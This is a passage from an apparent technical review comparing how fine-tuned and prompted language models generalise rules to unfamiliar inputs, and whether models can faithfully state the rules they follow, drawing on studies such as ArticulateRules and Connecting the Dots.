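The prompted model did better on both datasets, by a wider margin on the syllogisms, though the fine-tuned model still scored above chance on them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some syllogisms need only word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words have occurred together. The same association leads to wrong conclusions when "some" replaces "all".

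The biggest gap came from an older dataset of sentences about fictional celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, every training sentence gave the name first and the description second. The test gave the description and four possible names. The prompted model was nearly perfect, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Other celebrities had appeared in training with the description first, and the fine-tuned model always preferred their names because it had learned which names follow descriptions in general.

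The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with invented names. Fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse it directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that as evidence that eagles are birds. In-context learning was still moderately better overall, even though the prompt included only one document in eight (many facts appeared in several documents). It had almost no advantage on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the training documents gave only the parent category.

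Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to work out what each document implied when combined with the others. They added these inferences to the training documents and fine-tuned Gemini again. This narrowed or closed the gap on most tests, and the fine-tuned model often did better than the prompted one.

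The added sentences can include the same reversals that are being tested, so better scores don't show that the fine-tuned model became better at drawing inferences. It may have needed only to remember conclusions that another model had drawn. This may not matter to a developer who wants a model to use its knowledge flexibly, but it matters a lot when comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, because the improved fine-tuning depends on in-context learning to prepare its data.

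These results bear only indirectly on classification rules. A comparison logically implies its reversal, so the training data determine the right answer, whereas the lizard examples fit four rules and don't determine the labels of the mixed strings. The source of difficulty also differs. A fine-tuned model may have stored a fact in a form that it can retrieve in only one direction, but that wouldn't show whether it classifies by "lizard" or by the exclamation mark. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish their datasets from the input-output tasks of earlier comparisons.

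One of their preliminary experiments tested something closer to rule learning. The model had to apply an invented procedure, similar to taking a derivative, to mathematical expressions. Training covered some combinations of the procedure's rules, and the test used others. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples, and added inferences again helped fine-tuning. The advantage of in-context learning may therefore extend beyond facts. The held-out combinations resemble those in a partial exposure test, although here the model had to carry out several known steps together rather than decide which feature mattered.

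The syllogism results also appear to conflict with the transitive inference experiments, in which small transformers inferred a full ranking from their weights but not from their context. Those transformers had learned to use their context on a task they could solve by copying, whereas Gemini's pretraining presumably included much text in which people draw conclusions from what they have just read. The advantage of context in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from pretraining rather than from in-context learning itself.

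### Keeping the rule and moving the inputs

In de Wynter's experiments, the rule stayed the same while the test inputs moved gradually away from the examples. Eight of the nine tasks were yes-or-no problems, such as whether a string of bits contains an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Random processes with adjustable probabilities generated the inputs, which allowed the distance between the distribution of the examples, $P$, and that of the test inputs, $Q$, to be set exactly:

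$$\delta = \lVert P - Q \rVert_\infty.$$

This is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities in the two distributions. It took five values, ranging from 0, where the test inputs were like the examples, to 0.85.

Four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, received up to 100 examples. Accuracy generally rose with more examples and fell with distance, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts. A line fitted to accuracy across the five distances had an average slope of −1.4 with these prompts and −0.4 with examples alone. The models differed widely, with chain-of-thought slopes of −0.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and −2.7 for GPT-4o.

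Chain-of-thought prompts also gave the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks, so the prompts that used the examples best were among the least robust when inputs changed. De Wynter concludes that these prompts bias the model towards the distribution it has observed. Reasoning prompts showed a similar trade-off in the earlier experiments on grammar and word order.

A flat slope can also reflect low accuracy at every distance rather than robustness. When models had to calculate the final balance of a vending machine, their best average accuracy was 16%, and it hardly changed with distance because they had learned too little for it to fall much. Replacing both the instructions and the reasoning steps with random words also gave an average slope of about zero, with accuracy between 20% and 26%. The slopes are informative only alongside the accuracy at zero distance.

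The experiments can't show whether fine-tuning would have held up better, because they included no fine-tuned language model. They compared the prompted models with decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks trained on 2,000 examples. On about half of the tasks, the best of these beat the prompted models' average. These classifiers also lost accuracy as the inputs moved away from the training data, so the loss is not unique to in-context learning. The exception was the task of counting zeros, where a small network scored 95%, the highest score possible because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

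### Why the comparisons disagree

The four sets of experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Task | What changed at test | Data in the two modes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | telling valid strings from invalid ones | one to five rules of the grammar | same strings | AUC | about equal, and good only after one change |
| Mosbach and colleagues | deciding whether one sentence implies another | shared words no longer predict the answer | 16 examples each | accuracy on HANS | fine-tuning equal or ahead at most sizes; at 30 billion parameters, the checkpoint decides |
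| Lampinen and colleagues | drawing conclusions from invented facts | facts reversed or combined | same documents, but only an eighth of the largest sets in the prompt | choice among possible answers | context ahead until inferences were added to the fine-tuning data |
| de Wynter | nine problems about strings, graphs, mazes and sums | inputs further from the examples | no fine-tuned language model | accuracy and its slope | in-context accuracy fell with distance |

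A model that had learned the intended rule perfectly would pass HANS and keep its accuracy as the inputs shifted in de Wynter's tasks, but it would do worse on the changed grammars as more rules changed. This accounts for part of the disagreement. Because HANS and the changed grammars reward different things, a tie between fine-tuning and in-context learning on the grammars doesn't contradict a lead for either one on HANS.

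HANS and the reversal test both have right answers that a good learner could find, but fine-tuning did better on HANS and context did better on reversals. The most likely reason is that the models differed in how well they learn in context. Most of the OPT models could hardly do the inference task from a prompt, so 16 examples taught them more through fine-tuning. Gemini could already reverse a comparison in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it had to answer without the comparison there. If this is right, one strong model given both tests should show a smaller or reversed fine-tuning lead on HANS, while context should still lead on reversals.

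What the model learned to predict during fine-tuning may also matter. Mosbach and colleagues trained models to produce a label after a sentence pair, which is also what HANS requires. In the celebrity sentences, training made the model better at producing descriptions after names, but the test required names after descriptions. Fine-tuning might perform just as poorly on a classification task if the test gave the label and asked for an input.

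The number of examples also affects whether fine-tuning or in-context learning performs better. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning's advantage on the original language grew as they added strings. In most of the models they checked, adding strings to the prompt eventually stopped helping, even when more would fit. Comparisons with 16 and 500 examples can therefore give different results for the same model and task.

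### Can a prompt predict the result of fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised the same way, a developer could predict the effect of fine-tuning on some examples by putting them in a prompt. This would take much less compute, and the developer could find an unwanted rule before training it into the weights. The method would be useful only if the prompted model's answers predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to particular inputs, because two models with the same overall accuracy can fail on different ones.

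In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the losses from fine-tuning and in-context learning were most strongly correlated when both modes had only partly learned the language, and the correlation weakened as they improved. Prompting would therefore be least reliable for predicting how a thoroughly trained model behaves, which is usually what developers intend to use. The number-pair experiment also suggests that prompting is a poor guide to fine-tuned behaviour, since the two modes had similar accuracy but labelled the grid in different patterns.

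Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether prompting could produce a more surprising kind of generalisation seen after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a well-known person can make it adopt that person's persona when it answers unrelated questions. Putting such facts in a prompt had the same effect. But prompting with examples from three other datasets did not reproduce the unexpected behaviour that fine-tuning on them had caused. The researchers suggest that a prompt can cause such a change only if the model already has a coherent persona from pretraining that fits the examples.

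Prompting can therefore fail to reveal an effect that fine-tuning would have. If an unwanted behaviour appears after prompting, there is good reason to expect it after fine-tuning, but its absence is only weak evidence that the data are safe to train on.

A model can also be trained to predict how fine-tuning would change its answers. In one preliminary project, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on bad advice about different subjects, such as careers or finance, and recorded how each copy answered questions about other subjects. They then trained the original model to give the same answers when it had only a sample of the bad advice in its prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to do this even for subjects left out of its training, and it predicted the answers better than ordinary prompting did.

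A model with 0.5 billion parameters did not learn it well. The subject of the fine-tuning data made almost no difference to that model's answers, so a copy fine-tuned on another subject was a better guide to them. This is a useful baseline for any such method, because a prediction can look accurate just by matching what the model would say after almost any training. The researchers also could not test the cases where a prediction would be most valuable, because they failed to reproduce any truly surprising generalisation in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A person could probably have made the predictions that succeeded.

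A direct test for classification rules would compare a model's answers to every diagnostic input after fine-tuning on a set of examples with its answers when given the same examples in context. The test should also include several fine-tuning runs on the same data to show how predictable the outcome is. When two features are about equally strong, repeated runs can learn different ones, so no prompt could reliably predict the result of a single run, though it might still predict how often runs learn each feature.

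## Can a model state the rule it follows on unfamiliar inputs?

No set of test answers can single out one rule, but asking the model to state its rule provides a second kind of evidence. A stated rule such as "the string contains the word 'lizard'" assigns a label to every possible string, so an experimenter can use it to predict the model's answers on untested strings and then test those predictions.

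The check must include diagnostic inputs because a model's stated rule can match all its answers to familiar inputs even when the model follows a different rule. Suppose a model trained on the original lizard data states the "lizard" rule but follows the exclamation mark. The stated rule correctly predicts the model's answers to all familiar strings but is wrong on both mixed strings. If the model instead follows AND or OR, the stated rule is still right on all familiar strings but wrong on one of the two mixed strings.

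Sherburn and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of new inputs, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They built the ArticulateRules dataset to test whether models' explanations meet this standard.

### Simple rules about words

ArticulateRules has 29 rule templates, such as "contains the word W", "does not start with the word W" and "contains the word W and a digit". In the classification task, the model sees labelled strings, is told that a simple pattern explains the labels, and has to label another string. In two other tasks, it sees similar labelled strings and has to state the rule, either by choosing the one that fits from two options or by writing it in its own words.

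Sherburn and colleagues made out-of-distribution inputs by altering ordinary strings in 15 ways. They replaced "dog" with "canine", split "dog" into "d og", changed its case, added formatting symbols, or lengthened and shortened the string. One alteration replaced the whole string with an instruction to label the input True. The rules are literal, so a string with "scr ipts" doesn't contain "scripts". Some alterations leave the correct label unchanged, such as when a string loses two words but keeps the word the rule checks for.

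In the in-context version, each prompt had 64 examples. Half of them were altered, because ordinary strings don't show how the rule treats details such as capitalisation. The examples never included the kind of alteration being tested. In the fine-tuning version, Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 classification problems with ordinary strings, and then on 500 in which the final string was altered.

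Each of those training problems was itself a prompt with 32 labelled strings. The training could teach GPT-3 how to approach such problems and treat altered strings, but the specific rule and its word still came from the prompt. The fine-tuning version therefore doesn't test whether a model can state a rule stored only in its weights.

GPT-4 judged whether each free-form statement meant the same as the true rule. In a trial, its judgments matched a human's about 95% of the time. A statement of a different rule also counted as correct if it described the model's answers to both familiar and altered inputs. Sherburn and colleagues read 200 of the prompted models' 480 statements, and hundreds from the fine-tuned models, and found no such cases. Those statements all gave either the expected rule or one that contradicted the examples in the prompt.

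| | GPT-4, prompted | GPT-3, prompted | GPT-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule templates included | its best 3 | its best 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy on familiar inputs | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on altered inputs | 93.1% | 89.8% | 97.2% |
| Chose the right rule out of two | 100% | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Stated the right rule freely | 71.9% | 7.3% | 0% |

The prompted models were scored only on the three templates that each model classified most accurately, so GPT-4 would probably have stated fewer than 72% of the rules in the whole dataset. Even on its best templates, GPT-3 stated the rule in only 7 of 96 attempts and did no better than guessing when given two options, though it labelled nearly every familiar string correctly.

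The fine-tuned model averaged 53.6%, but its scores varied widely by rule. It chose the correct option 84% of the time for "contains the words W and W′" but only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W", far below the 50% expected from guessing. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may pick whichever option most resembles the inputs, which would sometimes give the right answer for the wrong reason.

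The model's accuracy on altered inputs also needs qualifying, because it had trained on the same kinds of alteration. Sherburn and colleagues also tested it on kinds left out of training. It reached 90% accuracy on all ten templates when the omitted kind was strings containing an instruction, on six when it was words split by spaces, and on only three when it was formatting symbols. Accuracy on the simplest template, "contains the word W", was 70% with unfamiliar formatting.

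Training on correct explanations helped little. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 such explanations from nine rule templates and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each template. It scored 40%, 15% and 5% on three templates and zero on the other seven. It often stated a wrong rule that mentioned the right word. When the rule was "contains the word 'broke'", it wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised.

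Fine-tuning may just add a simple classifier to the model's final activations, which the model cannot describe. Sherburn and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. The fall from 7% to zero is weak evidence for it, since GPT-3 could hardly state rules before fine-tuning either, and the prompts and templates differed between the two versions. GPT-4 would have been a better subject, but they did not fine-tune it.

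### Do newer models do better?

Sherburn and colleagues had completed most of their work by June 2023, using GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). Nobody appears to have published a replication of ArticulateRules on models from 2025 or 2026. Results on other tasks suggest that newer models are still worse at stating a rule than at using or recognising one.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text adventure. The model reads accounts of earlier quests and has to work out a rule, for example that a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed to defeat it and the guardian's role determines the weapon's colour. It then has to get the right weapon and use it. The accounts always contain enough information to recover the rule, which avoids the ambiguity of the lizard data.

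People outperformed the strongest model by 13% on average at completing quests efficiently, and by 30% at stating the rules. Only seven people took part. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so the largest models of 2026 might come closer.

*RuleForge* (2026), which tests models on the rules behind images, reports a larger gap. GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list 68.81% of the time but explained it correctly only 21.32% of the time. On new combinations of rules, it chose correctly more often (84.09%) but explained the rule correctly only 5.31% of the time. High multiple-choice accuracy therefore does not reliably show that a model can state the rule. Neither benchmark compares the model's statement with its answers to altered inputs, so neither shows whether today's models describe their own behaviour faithfully.

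### A report or a fresh guess?

In ArticulateRules, a model sees labelled strings both when it classifies and when it states the rule. It could therefore infer the rule afresh from the examples, without any access to how it had classified, and its statement could be right even if it had classified in some other way. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from introspection.

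High agreement between a model's stated rules and its answers doesn't remove the problem. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had GPT-4 sort objects such as "medium blue rectangle" according to hidden rules. GPT-4 was shown the correct labels for earlier objects, stated its current rule and then labelled the next set. On 34 rules built from "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or", its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the stated rules and the labels come from a common representation.

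But GPT-4 wrote the rule before it gave the labels, so it may have just applied the rule it had written. Having to state a rule also lowered its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, from 98.7% when it only labelled them to 93.4%.

GPT-4's final statements for three "exclusive or" rules, which require one feature or another but not both, suggest that it could label better than it could explain. The statements fitted 74%, 71% and 53% of the labels, so their errors total 102 percentage points. When GPT-4 only labelled, its average error was 1.3%, which totals about 44 points over all 34 rules. It therefore can't have been following rules this poor in all three cases when it only labelled, unless the statements fitted the last quarter of the objects much better than the rest.

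An experimenter can test more directly whether the stated rule is a fresh guess by changing what the model sees just before it states the rule. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary draft from Brown University, reports this test on a small Llama 3.1 model that labelled an object and then stated the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time when the researchers swapped the model's own label, say from False to True, and about 80% of the time when they asked about a different object with the same correct label.

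They also copied activations between runs to find a place in the network where a change would alter both the label and the stated rule. Some changes altered the label, but none of these also altered the stated rule. These results are consistent with a model that composes its explanation after answering, partly to suit the answer. However, the activation test covered only two rules, with one run each, and the model was too small to classify and explain reliably. A larger model might behave differently. In the same draft, Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters did better than GPT-4 at stating rules, although the scoring methods weren't identical.

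### Stating a function with no examples in view

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short items about 19 simple functions, each identified only by a random name such as "rkadzu". About half of the items gave one input and its output, such as 19 and 6. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model what a function computes, with no examples in the prompt from which it could make a fresh guess. The model could answer with a definition in Python, such as `x // 3`, which divides by 3 and rounds down.

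The training data never included a definition or a request for one. The model gave correct definitions for most of the simple functions but had difficulty with those combining multiplication and addition. To check that it was not just naming common functions, the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about a different name. The model also did well when trained on functions with large constants, such as x + 883.

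GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its prompt, without letting it reason in writing, than when they fine-tuned it. This doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better for stating rules, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning could do, and for the functions task the fine-tuned model had seen about 5,000 examples relevant to each question. They take the poor in-context results as a sign that the fine-tuned model had worked out the functions during training. If the model couldn't infer them from 200 examples in its prompt, it probably wasn't recalling training examples and inferring the functions from those when questioned.

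These results show that fine-tuning on separate examples can teach a model more than a list of inputs and outputs. The model could also invert the functions, even though the input always came first in training. One of the 19 functions was the remainder after dividing by 2, which classifies numbers as odd or even. The simple-classifier hypothesis therefore can't hold for fine-tuning in general, but it may still explain GPT-3's failure on ArticulateRules.

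Several differences could explain the contrast with that failure. GPT-3.5 was a newer model trained on far more examples, and each function had a fixed name that the model could associate with what it learned. ArticulateRules used the same "True" and "False" labels for every rule. When the researchers removed the names and trained GPT-3.5 on a mixture of two functions, it still identified the pair more often than their baseline, but it performed poorly.

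Even if a model gives a correct definition with no examples in view, it might have learned one representation that produces the definition and another that produces the numbers. To test this, researchers would have to change the representation behind the definition and see whether the numbers changed too.

### When answers and statements disagree

The evidence that a model follows the intended rule is strongest when the model both labels unfamiliar inputs correctly and states the rule. GPT-4 did both for most of its best templates. Its accuracy on altered strings rules out many shortcuts, and its statement shows that it can formulate the rule. However, it might still fail on an untested alteration, and the stated rule might be a guess unrelated to how it labels inputs.

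GPT-3 usually classified inputs correctly but stated the rule wrongly, which is not evidence that it used a shortcut. Loo and colleagues point out that people can also learn rules implicitly that they can't put into words. The experimenter should first check whether the stated rule gives the same answers as the intended one on all the inputs tested so far. If it does, the experimenter can test new inputs on which the two rules give different answers. If the stated rule contradicts answers the model has already given, as GPT-3's did, the statement is better evidence of how well the model explains than of how it classifies.

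A statement can be faithful even when both it and the model's answers are wrong. A model that labels by the exclamation mark and says so has missed the intended rule but described its own behaviour correctly, which helps a developer identify the shortcut. In Loo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 often gave wrong rules that predicted its own answers. Its statements agreed with its labels 96.3% of the time, but only 15 of its 34 final statements were equivalent to the true rule. For "circle and blue", for example, it wrote "large and blue". A statement that predicts neither the correct labels nor the model's own helps little in finding the rule.

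The remaining combination, wrong answers with a correct statement, is the most likely to mislead a developer. For example, the model that classifies strings by the exclamation mark may still state the "lizard" rule, perhaps because its pretraining makes a rule about a word seem more likely. It can formulate the intended rule, but its answers to the mixed strings show that it doesn't use it. A developer who read the explanation and tested only familiar strings would miss the shortcut.

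A mismatch can also arise without any shortcut, since a model may know the right fact and fail to apply it. In another *Connecting the Dots* task, GPT-3.5 was trained on distances between known cities and a hidden one, such as Paris labeled "City 50337". With no distances in the prompt, it named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. It also predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but it did worse for cities less than 2,000 km away, which the training data had excluded. The researchers think it had trouble producing distances outside the range it had seen.

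An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether a rival rule predicts the errors. If the exclamation-mark rule predicts every wrong answer, a shortcut is the better explanation. Ambiguous wording can also make a model's stated rule seem to conflict with its answers. For example, "Contains the word 'cat'" doesn't specify whether "CAT" counts, so a model that accepts capitals hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

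Comparing fine-tuning runs on identical data could better test whether a model's stated rule reports what it learned or is only a guess, because such runs sometimes learn different features when two are about equally strong. The experimenter would take one copy that follows "lizard" and one that follows the exclamation mark, and ask each for its rule with no examples in the prompt. If each copy named the feature it followed, and this held across many pairs of features, the statements would have to depend on what each copy had learned, because guesses from the shared training data should not consistently match each copy's behaviour.
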